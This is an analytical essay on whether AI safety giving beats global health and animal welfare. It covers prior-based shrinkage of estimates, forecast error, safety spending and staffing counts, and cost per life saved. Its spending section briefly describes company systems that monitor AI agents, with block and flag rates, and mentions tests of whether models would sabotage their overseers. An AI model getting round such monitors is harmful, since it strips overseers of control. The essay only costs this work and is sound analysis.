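The speculative charities do badly in this simulation partly because titotal gave both groups the same spread of true effects. The weight $\alpha$ depends only on the ratio of $s$ to $\sigma$. If the speculative group's true effects also varied four times as much, its estimates would need no extra shrinkage, and its best charities really would be far better than any in the other group. People who favour AI safety often believe something like this about neglected causes with very high stakes.

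### A worked example in powers of ten

The good that charities do per dollar varies by several powers of ten, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to its logarithm. In this invented example, each unit is a power of ten and zero is the typical charity. The prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of charities are between a tenth as good and ten times as good as the typical one. We estimate that an AI safety programme is 1,000 times as good as the typical charity (3 units), with an error of 1.5 units, or a factor of about 32 in either direction. We estimate that a health programme is 10 times as good (1 unit), with an error of 0.3 units, or a factor of two. Before shrinkage, the AI programme leads by a factor of 100, the same margin as in 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide.

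Shrinkage removes nearly all of the AI programme's hundredfold lead over the health programme. For the AI programme, $\alpha=1/(1+1.5^2)=0.31$, so its estimate shrinks from 3 units to 0.92, or 8.4 times the typical charity. For the health programme, $\alpha=1/(1+0.3^2)=0.92$, so its estimate shrinks from 1 unit to about 0.92, or 8.3 times the typical charity.

But these are medians. Uncertainty that is symmetrical in powers of ten is lopsided in the amount of good done: starting from 10, one unit up adds 90 and one unit down takes away only 9. The mean is therefore higher than the median, by an amount that depends on the remaining variance $w^2$:

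$$\text{mean}=\text{median}\times10^{\,w^2\ln(10)/2}\approx\text{median}\times10^{\,1.15\,w^2}$$

The remaining variance is 0.69 for AI and 0.08 for health, which makes the mean 6.3 times the median for AI and 1.2 times the median for health. The means are about 52 for AI and 10 for health, so AI still leads fivefold. Shrinkage has removed most of AI's lead in the mean and all of its lead in the median. As with the probability of catastrophe, a donor who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean.

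With this prior, a charity chosen at random has a mean of 14 times the typical charity, because a few charities in the upper tail are hundreds of times as good. That is more than the 10 we expect from the health programme after a careful evaluation. No amount of error in the AI programme's estimate could therefore put it behind, because its mean falls only toward 14 as the error grows. Few donors would prefer a random charity to one that careful study had found to be ten times as good as usual. This is a reason to be suspicious of the prior's upper tail, which supplies most of AI's remaining lead.

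### The width and centre of the prior

The result is very sensitive to how much we think charities differ. Keeping both estimates and both errors the same, and changing only the prior's standard deviation, gives:

| Prior standard deviation, in powers of ten | AI median | Health median | AI mean | Health mean | AI mean divided by health mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
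| 1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 52 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 9.2 | 620 | 12 | 54 |

With the narrow prior, health comes first on either average, but with the wide one, AI keeps about half of its original lead. All three priors are defensible descriptions of how much charities vary. We can't choose between them by looking at estimates, because the spread of estimates mixes real differences with error.

People can disagree about how widely charities vary in cost-effectiveness without noticing. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's article, took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for about $100, and supposed that a charity this effective was in the top 5%. If the cost of saving a life varied by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of such charities, a typical one would need about $4,500 to save a life. If it varied only by a factor of ten, a typical one would need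 about $260. Barry thought GiveWell held something like the first view and Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate, held something like the second.

Whether the two programmes should share a prior matters just as much. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and had no data for any of them. In the worked example, if a typical AI safety project is only a tenth as good as a typical charity, perhaps because most research leads nowhere, centring the AI prior there lowers the programme's mean from 52 to about 11, almost level with health. If a typical project is instead ten times as good, because so few people work on the problem, the mean rises to about 260.

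Logarithms also can't represent a programme that achieves nothing or does harm. A 50% chance that the AI programme is worthless would halve its mean to 26, and a chance that it speeds up dangerous technology would lower it further. Ord noted that even health programmes don't fit a lognormal curve, since some have negative effects.

### The reply on LessWrong

The most detailed reply to Karnofsky is Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), published on the forum LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, paid for it. Kaas accepts that noisy estimates need shrinking but warns against shrinking an estimate whose author has already allowed for a prior. His main objection is that Karnofsky's models count against existential risk charities only because their priors almost entirely rule out very high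 returns.

In one of Karnofsky's charts, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. Under that prior, a true value of 10 is about $10^{22}$ times less likely than a true value of 0. Kaas cites the researcher Carl Shulman's point that priors like this fail on known cases. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones, yet under a normal prior the odds of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the median are one in hundreds of billions. This is a good objection to a normal prior on the good done per dollar, but it is much weaker against a normal prior on the logarithm of that quantity. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, a factor of several hundred is less than three standard deviations.

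Kaas also tried to calculate how sceptical a donor would have to be to choose international aid over research on AI risk. Anna Salamon had estimated in a talk that the research saves about eight expected lives per dollar, and Kaas assumed that aid saves one life for about $1,000. If Salamon's estimate is either right or worthless, aid is the better choice only if the chance that the estimate is right is below about 1 in 10,000. With GiveWell's more recent figures of $3,000 to $5,500 per life, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 44,000.

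That would be an extreme prior, but only because eight lives per dollar is an extreme estimate. Suppose AI work is 100 times as good as health work if the estimate is right and worthless if it is wrong. Then AI falls behind if the chance of the estimate being right is below 1%, and a donor could reasonably be that sceptical of a calculation built on several guesses. At a 5% chance, AI keeps a fivefold lead, about the same as in the worked example. Kaas's argument therefore supports AI's lead much better when the estimated margin is enormous than when it is the size 80,000 Hours now publishes.

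Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of achieving at least $X$ falls faster than $X$ rises. If it doesn't, the largest claims dominate every decision, as in Pascal's mugging. Kaas showed that AI risk can stay in contention even under a prior where the probability does fall faster. In the example, the share of charities that save at least $x$ lives per million dollars is $(10/x)^{1.5}$. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger result is 100 times as large and 1,000 times as rare, so the extra rarity outweighs the extra size by only a factor of ten.

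Strong evidence can overcome a one-in-a-million prior. Kaas gives the example of meeting a friend in a foreign country, where the odds against it being that person may be billions to one, yet a good look is enough to make you nearly certain. Most of the million charities are easy to exclude because they aren't attempting anything on that scale. A one-in-a-million hypothesis has to reach a probability of about 1% to match the expected value of a sure thing that is a hundredth as good. That takes evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Knowing what a charity is trying to do might supply much of that. The rest has to come from evidence that its work succeeds, and in AI safety nobody can check that as quickly as they can recognize a friend.

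Kaas takes a more ambitious argument, the "charity doomsday argument", from Shulman. If humanity survives to build a vast and lasting civilisation, then some work, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, has been immensely cost-effective. A narrow prior implies that no charity is immensely cost-effective, so it would also imply that humanity has no such future, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from statistics about charities.

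The researcher Nick Beckstead replied that this holds only if the prior leaves out indirect effects. Saving a child's life also has a small influence on economic growth, on later generations and perhaps on the chance of a catastrophe. If ordinary charity also affects the far future, every charity may have enormous effects, with only modest differences between charities. Karnofsky took the same view in the comments, explaining that the prior concerned how good an action is relative to other actions. Kaas had tried to estimate one indirect effect of aid, the earlier settlement of space through faster growth, and found it tiny compared with the effect of reducing extinction risk. Beckstead's reply therefore depends on other indirect effects, such as making societies more stable, which are much harder to estimate.

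Karnofsky also agreed with Kaas's title. The 2011 article criticized charities that rely on high stakes to make up for a weak case that they can help, and he thought an existential risk charity with a strong case could still deserve support. Neither thought the mathematics settled how strong the case for AI safety was.

### Measuring the error, and how it grows with time

The formula also needs a value for $s$, and the obvious way to get one is to compare past predictions with results. One such comparison, *Forecasting Social Science*, covers 100 research projects and 53,298 forecasts, with results so far for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. The formula assumes that errors average out to zero, so an analyst has to subtract any average overestimate separately.

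There is much less evidence about forecasts over decades. A review by Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence, and that most of their forecasts had no simple baseline for comparison. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* points out that most research on forecasting concerns what the world will be like. Donors instead need to know what difference an action will make.

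David Rhys Bernard measured errors of this second kind in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. Bernard used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, that followed participants for between 5 and 20 years. Bernard fitted a statistical model to other data on how short-term outcomes relate to long-term ones, used it to predict each programme's long-run effect from its early results, and compared the prediction with the effect the trial eventually found. Some effects are easier to predict than others, so the main analysis compares predictions of the same effect made from different points in time, such as the ten-year effect of deworming on income predicted from two years of data and from six.

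After Bernard removed a small average bias, the squared error grew by 0.0009 a year, in units based on the standard deviation of each outcome. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no growth at all. Bernard then assumed that the growth continues indefinitely and put it into the shrinkage formula, with a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 0.054, the variance of the true effects across the trials. The weight on a forecast $t$ years ahead is

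$$\alpha(t)=\frac{0.054}{0.054+0.0009\,t}$$

The weight is 75% at 20 years and 50% at 60 years. By Rethink Priorities' figures, it falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. (The introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, which don't follow from these inputs.) Under other assumptions about how fast the error grows, the weight reaches 10% after anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years.

Even the slow decline has a large effect over longtermist timescales. Suppose a programme produces the same benefit every year for a billion years. Without shrinkage, the total is ten million times the benefit of the first century. If we weight each year by $\alpha(t)$, the billion years are worth about 1,000 years of full benefit and the first century about 59, so the total is only 17 times the benefit of the first century. The far future would still count for more than the present, but other corrections could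 plausibly cancel a factor of that size.

That calculation extrapolates 20 years of data by a factor of 50 million and assumes that the prior's spread stays constant. If the true effects of our actions become more varied at the same rate as the errors, the weight never falls. One commenter argued that the effects should instead become less varied, because an action today can probably change the world more in ten years than in ten million. The weight would then fall faster. The benefit may also grow with the population. If it grew in proportion to time, it would offset the decline in the weight, and distant centuries would each add about the same amount.

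The model also fits development programmes better than extinction prevention. The effect of a cash grant can fade or compound in ways that become harder to predict every year. Extinction is permanent, so most of the uncertainty about preventing it is about whether a catastrophe was coming in the next few decades and whether the work helped to stop it. The rest is about how long humanity would have lasted and how good its future would have been. Bernard acknowledges that a model with stable states might suit such cases better, but says its parameters would be much harder to estimate. Bernard also defends the simpler model by arguing that a lower risk of extinction still produces a stream of expected benefits over time.

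The weighting makes little difference to the estimated benefits for people alive today, because most of the lives that AI safety work might save are at stake within a few decades, when a forecast still gets more than half the weight. It could matter much more for the comparison with factory farming, because 80,000 Hours attributes AI's lead there mainly to effects on the very long term.

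## Spending and staffing records, with company safety work counted

The money and staff devoted to a problem should be easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe or the right prior for a charity. They matter a great deal here because most of AI risk's lead over global health comes from its neglectedness. But the usual totals for AI safety mix different kinds of workers and money, and they leave out most of the safety work done by AI companies.

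### What the 80,000 Hours figures include

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control, and that the field receives about $1 billion a year. (Control means safeguards that prevent disaster even if an AI system turns out to be misaligned.)

The first figure is based on a September 2025 count of the field. Across 113 organisations, the count found about 600 full-time staff doing technical work and 500 doing other work, such as policy and advocacy. Nearly half of the 1,000 are therefore not alignment or control researchers in the ordinary sense.

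The count includes 110 company staff, about a tenth of the total. Of these, 90 are technical staff (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta) and 20 are non-technical staff, split evenly between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three government bodies (the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) have 135 people between them. The count includes nobody at xAI or at any Chinese AI company.

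These numbers are rough, because the person who compiled them estimated each organisation's staff mostly from its website. The count listed 10 technical safety staff at one academic centre, but a researcher there said it had 18. A researcher at another centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. One organisation appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The bigger problem is probably that the count misses people who do safety research at places that don't call themselves safety organisations.

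80,000 Hours describes the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude figure for government and grant funding, so it excludes company spending. The estimate is deliberately high, to avoid exaggerating how neglected the problem is. Dividing it by the headcount gives almost $1 million per person, which also suggests the estimate is high.

### What donors, governments and companies spend

The best available figure for philanthropic funding of AI safety in 2024 is $110 million to $130 million, about an eighth of $1 billion. It comes from *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki article that compiles other people's estimates. Governments would have to supply the rest, at least $870 million, and there is no comparable total for them. The 135 people at the three government bodies can't cost anywhere near that much a year, so $1 billion was too high for 2024 unless governments also give out very large grants.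 Funding may have grown a lot since then.

No one has published a dollar total for safety work across the AI companies either. The most informative disclosure is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how they divide their compute (the use of computer chips to train, study and run AI models). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026.

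We can turn that share into a rough upper limit in dollars. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Six percent of that is $2.4 billion. The true figure for safety research is lower, because the 6% applies only to research and much of the compute serves customers. If research took half of the compute, safety would get $1.2 billion. Both figures assume that one week in July was typical.

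The compute share excludes salaries. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its total safety effort. A team of fifty people who mostly read transcripts and design tests would add very little to it.

Even the upper limit was far lower a year earlier. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's 2025 spending on computing and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, and 6% of that is $440 million. If that share stayed constant, safety compute would have grown more than fivefold in a year without anyone deciding to give safety a higher priority.

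Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance investors' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI, but this doesn't commit it to spending any particular sum. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main findings from a close reading of the filing, including $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in compute commitments, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. If so, the filing is a poor guide to how much Anthropic actually spends on safety.

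The best figure for OpenAI is again a proportion. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate of the cost of its new monitoring. Monitoring $1 billion of compute this way would cost about another $200 million. The total depends on how much of OpenAI's work the monitoring covers and whether monitoring counts as safety spending.

### What counts as safety work

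AI companies use the word "safety" for several different activities. Engineers who stop a chatbot from inventing facts are making a more reliable product. Filters that block instructions for making a biological weapon prevent misuse and protect the company from lawsuits. Researchers who test whether a model would sabotage the people overseeing it are working on loss of control, the risk that puts AI at the top of the ranking. A company could include any or all of these in its safety budget.

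Monitoring is especially hard to classify. Anthropic runs a system that checks its AI agents' actions before they happen. IT之家 reports that the system examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to a person. Such monitoring could catch an AI system trying to escape human control, but it also catches agents that are about to delete the wrong files, which any business would pay to prevent. An accountant could reasonably classify the spending as safety, security or part of the cost of running agents.

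Company safety work counts toward the total used to measure neglectedness to the extent that it lowers the risk of catastrophe, even if the company would do it anyway for profit. Critics and defenders of the ranking often confuse the question of whether the work lowers that risk with the question of whether the company would do it anyway. Suppose a company discovers a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, purely because its customers want honest products. A donor who was about to fund the same discovery no longer needs to, and the company's motive doesn't change how much good the donor's next dollar can do.

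The profit motive matters more for predicting what companies will do next. If they have strong commercial reasons to solve a problem, a donor who pays for early work on it may only bring the solution forward by a year. Without those reasons, companies could stop funding the work when money gets tight.

Some work presented as safety also makes AI systems more capable. Better techniques for getting models to follow instructions make the models more useful, and therefore more profitable to scale up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes this effect in an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed division before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless safety research also speeds up capabilities.

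Gan's results also suggest that company compute could be a large part of any solution. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting estimate. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, a rate nobody has measured. But if they are even roughly right, the companies' billions matter to a donor with a few hundred million dollars.

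### How company spending changes the value of the next dollar

We can express the judgement about relevance as a fraction $f$, the number of philanthropic dollars that one company dollar replaces. If a company spends $10 million on reliability and only a tenth of it helps prevent loss of control as much as a donor's money would, $f$ is 0.1. For work that increases the danger, $f$ is negative.

Let $P$ be spending by donors and governments and $C$ be company spending, so that the effective total is $P+fC$. If each doubling of the total solves the same share $k$ of the problem, the share solved is $k\log_2(P+fC)$ plus a constant. The value of one more philanthropic dollar is the derivative with respect to $P$:

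$$\frac{d}{dP}\,k\log_2(P+fC)=\frac{k}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{1}{P+fC}$$

An analyst who leaves out the companies has $1/P$ where this formula has $1/(P+fC)$. Counting them therefore divides the value of the next dollar by

$$\frac{P+fC}{P}=1+\frac{fC}{P}$$

The table shows this divisor when $P$ is $1 billion. The company figures are invented.

| Company spending | $f=0.05$ | $f=0.2$ | $f=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
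| $1 billion | 1.05 | 1.2 | 2 |
| $10 billion | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| $50 billion | 3.5 | 11 | 51 |

With $10 billion of company spending, a hundredfold lead over global health would fall to about 33-fold at $f=0.2$ and about ninefold at $f=1$. Eliminating the lead would take $99 billion of fully relevant company spending.

The hundredfold margin in the 2026 guide already allows for some of this correction, because it assumes that AI gets $3 billion, or 1% of global health's roughly $300 billion. The effective total is also $3 billion when $f$ is 0.2 and companies spend $10 billion, so the published margin then needs no further reduction. At $f=1$ the total is $11 billion, 3.7 times the guide's figure, and the lead falls to about 27-fold.

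Updating the spending figures affects the scores from about 2017 much more. Wiblin scored AI's neglectedness on annual funding of $10 million, and AI's reconstructed lead over global health was about a thousandfold. Raising the funding to $1 billion alone cuts that lead to tenfold. Then adding $10 billion of company work cuts it to about threefold at $f=0.2$ and eliminates it at $f=1$. The growth in ordinary funding since 2017 would thus reduce the old lead by a larger factor than either assumption about companies.

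The actual records suggest a smaller correction than the invented $10 billion does, though they are incomplete. With $120 million for philanthropy and the $2.4 billion upper limit for Anthropic's safety compute, the effective total is $0.6 billion at $f=0.2$, which is less than the $1 billion that 80,000 Hours already uses, and $2.5 billion at $f=1$, which is two and a half times that figure. Including governments, salaries and every other company would raise both totals. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each spent as much as Anthropic's upper limit, the total at $f=1$ would be about $10 billion, close to the invented case.

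Counting people gives an even smaller correction, because it leaves out the companies' heavy spending on compute. If the companies really had ten times the 110 safety staff listed, the field would have about 2,100 people instead of 1,100, and the value of one more person would fall by about half. A donor who thinks the field mainly lacks skilled researchers should give more weight to the headcount. But that is becoming harder to defend as AI systems take over research work, because a staff list misses much of the effort when compute can do a researcher's job. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although Claude models also did the grading.

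All of this assumes that $k$ stays the same when the total changes, which fails if $k$ was derived from the effect of a particular sum. Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically, and Todd thinks later spending buys far less than earlier spending did.

Adding $fC$ to $P$ also treats the two kinds of money as substitutes, when each may sometimes make the other more valuable. Outside researchers can invent a test for dangerous behaviour, but only a company can run it on an unreleased model and delay the release if the model fails. If nobody at the company does that, the outside work may achieve nothing. In that case, the first company spending on safety makes donations more valuable, and the formula overstates the correction.

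### Whether the problem has outgrown the spending

Defenders of the ranking can reply that the danger has grown faster than the effort to contain it. Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of about $40 billion in late 2026, while the number of people in AI safety rose only from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025.

This supports a higher estimate of the risk, but it doesn't directly make the next safety dollar more valuable. Suppose progress depends on the ratio of safety resources $R$ to capability resources $K$. With logarithmic returns,

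$$k\log_2\frac{R}{K}=k\log_2 R-k\log_2 K$$

The second term doesn't contain $R$, so the value of another dollar is still proportional to $1/R$ however large $K$ becomes. Faster capability growth therefore makes the world worse off without making another dollar more valuable.

The result changes if effort moves the risk along the logistic curve, since an extra dollar then reduces the risk $r$ in proportion to $r(1-r)/R$. If rapid progress raised the risk from 1% to 10%, $r(1-r)$ would rise from 0.0099 to 0.09. That would offset a ninefold increase in safety resources $R$, which is nearly the whole correction for $10 billion of fully relevant company work. Spending records don't show whether the risk has risen that much. An analyst who already uses a recent, higher estimate of the risk shouldn't add this effect again.

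### Parts of AI risk that companies mostly leave alone

Company safety work is spread unevenly across AI risks. 80,000 Hours says only tens of people work directly on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power, which it ranks nearly level with loss of control. Company safety teams have less reason to work on this problem, since their employers are among those who might gain the power. Most of their work would have an $f$ close to zero for this problem, except research on detecting hidden loyalties in models.

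If 50 people work on concentration of power and 1,000 on loss of control, and the two problems are equally large and solvable, one more person achieves 20 times as much on the first. That would more than offset an elevenfold correction to the second. But the evidence for "tens of people" is weak. 80,000 Hours' note on the figure cites a table of historical incomes, apparently by mistake. A field can also be small because few people have found anything useful to do in it, in which case the two problems are not equally solvable.

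### Counting the rivals in the same way

Pandemic prevention shows how much the spending total depends on the weights. 80,000 Hours reports that the world spent about $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, mostly through governments. It discounts this heavily, because most of the money goes to things like vaccines for known diseases, which wouldn't help against a new engineered virus. It cites a biosecurity expert's estimate that the relevant total is $1 billion to $10 billion, which implies an average $f$ of 0.008 to 0.08.

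Critics who accept this discount for pandemics but count every company safety dollar in full are applying a double standard. With the pandemic weights, $10 billion of company AI safety work would add only $80 million to $800 million to the total, and the value of the next dollar would fall by less than half. Company work on loss of control may deserve a higher weight than vaccines for familiar diseases, but showing that would require examining what the companies do.

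The same applies to factory farming, for which 80,000 Hours counts about $400 million a year of philanthropy. The ten-year campaigns for cage-free eggs also raised the cost of an egg by one to three cents. If each of the roughly 1 billion hens they helped laid about 250 eggs during a year outside a cage, producers and their customers paid an extra $2.5 billion to $7.5 billion over the ten years, or $250 million to $750 million a year. An analyst who counts the cost of OpenAI's monitoring as AI safety spending should count these egg costs too. At $f=1$, counting them would divide the value of the next dollar for farmed animals by 1.6 to 2.9, similar to the correction for AI when $10 billion of company work gets a weight of 0.05 to 0.2.

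## Cost per life saved when only people alive today count

To compare AI safety with malaria prevention in dollars per life, suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. If a programme costs $C$ and lowers the probability of that catastrophe by $\Delta r$, then

$$\text{cost per expected life saved}=\frac{C}{\Delta r\times 8\text{ billion}}$$

Reducing the risk by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million lives. At $3,000 to $5,500 a life, saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost $240 billion to $440 billion, if they could absorb so much money. AI safety work is more cost-effective if it achieves the same reduction for less. To be ten times as cost-effective, it would have to do so for $24 billion to $44 billion, and to be a hundred times as cost-effective, for $2.4 billion to $4.4 billion.

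Cutting a 10% risk by a hundredth lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves only 8 million lives. The formula also assumes that everyone dies, so preventing an AI-enabled power grab, which might kill few people, counts for much less on this measure.

### The argument that present lives are reason enough

*"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argued that people who work on existential risk don't need to persuade anyone to care about distant descendants. Alexander thought that caring about the far future rarely changes what a thoughtful person should do. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If that AI is unaligned, it could kill most people now under 50, along with everyone they know. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the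 apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. He thought that spending the same amount on existential risk could probably achieve a much higher chance of preventing it.

Neel Nanda's *Post 45*, also from 2022, claimed that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda considered these claims enough to justify working on either risk, and his own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%. He works on AI safety, but he doesn't really identify as a longtermist and gives distant future people much less weight than present ones.

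Both of Nanda's claims are about scale. One reader objected that you also need a good plan for lowering the 1%, and some people in the field doubt that most safety research lowers it. Nanda acknowledged that someone could accept both claims and still justifiably put global poverty or factory farming first. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, warned that any agreement between longtermists and people who focus on the present is fragile and could end as more money flows into the field. To find out whether present lives are enough, we need to know how much it costs to reduce the risk.

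### Lifland's comparison of causes

In August 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland tried to estimate the cost of saving one current human life, or doing an equal amount of good, through each of several causes. He compared them because he found it suspicious that the same work should come first whether or not future people matter.

| Kind of work | Main inputs | Cost per life or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
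| Existential risk in general | A proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion per basis point | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About 10 times as effective as global health | $450 |
| Biological risk | $250 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk, then a hundredfold adjustment | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths | $1,250 |
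| Global health | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

AI ranks first among the specific causes, but it is only 12 times as cost-effective as global health and 1.2 times as cost-effective as animal welfare. Lifland treated costs within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as roughly equal, because the inputs were so uncertain. He concluded that giving existential risk strong priority may require caring about future people.

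The AI figure starts from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that this spending would have to continue for 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and that it would remove 1% of the existing risk. He used Toby Ord's 10% estimate of that risk. Using the 3% median of the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead raises the cost to $1,250 a life, and using the superforecasters' 0.38% raises it to about $9,900, roughly twice what GiveWell's charities spend to save a life. If we accept the rest of Lifland's inputs, whether AI safety saves lives for less money than malaria prevention depends on which forecasters we believe.

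AI's lead over the other catastrophes is even less secure. The original estimate for biological risk was $104,000 a life, based on a published paper and Ord's 3% risk. The paper called its own estimate conservative, so Lifland considered figures 10 to 100 times lower and chose the lowest, partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he combined 80,000 Hours' range of 10 to 85% for the chance of a war this century with the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of the deaths it would cause. He assumed that nuclear risk was as easy to reduce as biological risk, but used a price of $25 billion, about ten times what his final biological figure implies. At the lower price, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 a life and rank ahead of AI. A tenfold cut may be too large, since part of the biological adjustment was for smaller pandemics, but a threefold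 cut would bring nuclear war nearly level with AI.

Lifland called the animal figure especially rough, because of the usual difficulty of weighing an animal's welfare against a human's.

### Objections to the comparison

One commenter pointed out that the range for existential risk in general came from a discussion of how much donors should be willing to pay to reduce the risk by a basis point, so it isn't evidence about what any project achieves. Similarly, a proposal that GiveWell fund anything that saves a life for $500 wouldn't show that such charities exist. The commenter suspected that estimates for particular projects had influenced the threshold, and wanted to see them. Some of those projects might be shelters that help humanity recover from a catastrophe, which would do little for most of the 8 billion people in the formula. Lifland added a note that the range might deserve a moderate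 penalty for this reason.

Other cost guesses were just as informal. One commenter supposed that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost $100 billion, or $12,500 per life saved among people alive today. Another thought it would cost less than $10 billion, or less than $1,250 per life. GiveWell's benchmark lies between the two costs per life.

A different objection is that people alive today will age and die over the century, so a later catastrophe would take fewer years of life from them. For a rough correction, suppose their remaining lifespans are spread evenly from 0 to 80 years. A catastrophe $t$ years from now would take an average of $(80-t)^2/160$ years from each of them. That is 40 years if it happens today, 22.5 if it happens in 20 years and 5.6 if it happens in 50. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years, Lifland's $375 for AI becomes the equivalent of $1,000 per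 child for a catastrophe in 20 years, and $4,000 for one in 50. This correction would nearly eliminate AI's lead over global health if the danger were 50 years away. The correction matters less if transformative AI could arrive as soon as 2030, as 80,000 Hours thinks.

Counting only beings alive today lowers the value of animal welfare work much more than that of AI safety work. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and after a cage-free reform, egg producers put the next flock in better housing rather than moving the hens already in cages. Few if any of the birds that benefit are alive when someone donates, so cage-free campaigns get almost no value and AI's 1.2-fold lead over animal welfare becomes enormous. Malaria charities lose little, because they spend donations within a year or two and mostly protect children who have already been born. But few people would say that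 helping a hen is worthless because she won't hatch until next year. A donor who counts hens that haven't hatched yet can't easily ignore the children who will be born before an AI catastrophe.

Benjamin Todd objected that spending on risk reduction has diminishing returns. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion, nearly the same break-even price as above. He thought this was achievable, since the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities for reducing risk. The first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, making it about 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. But the next might cost $100 billion or more, making it less than twice as cost-effective.

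Todd expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, whatever any one donor did. An extra donation would therefore fund work that had just missed out, which he guessed would be 10 to 100 times less effective than the first billion dollars. If the first billion saves lives at $375 each, work that is 10 times less effective costs $3,750 per life, about the same as GiveWell's recommended charities, and work that is 100 times less effective costs $37,500. Todd concluded that people who care only about the present generation probably shouldn't be advised to give to existential risk, but that moderate concern for future generations would be enough to put it first.

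Lifland wasn't sure that returns fall so fast. He thought AI safety might be too immature to have easy projects that the first donors could use up. He also doubted whether past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm, a doubt that also weakens the case for donating. The growth in spending since then supports Todd's view. If returns are logarithmic, adding $100 million a year to a field that receives $10 million, the figure Wiblin used in about 2017, achieves 25 times as much as adding it to one that receives $1 billion. If 80,000 Hours' old estimate was for the smaller field, the extra $100 million would now save the lives of people alive today at about $9,400 each.

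Alexander also replied to Lifland that he doubted such rough numbers could settle much, but that his own view depended on human extinction being extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That is a modest form of concern for the future.

### Why passing a cost-benefit test is easier

Governments pay far more to save a life than GiveWell's charities do, so existential risk work can easily be worth funding by government standards. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this case for the United States. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

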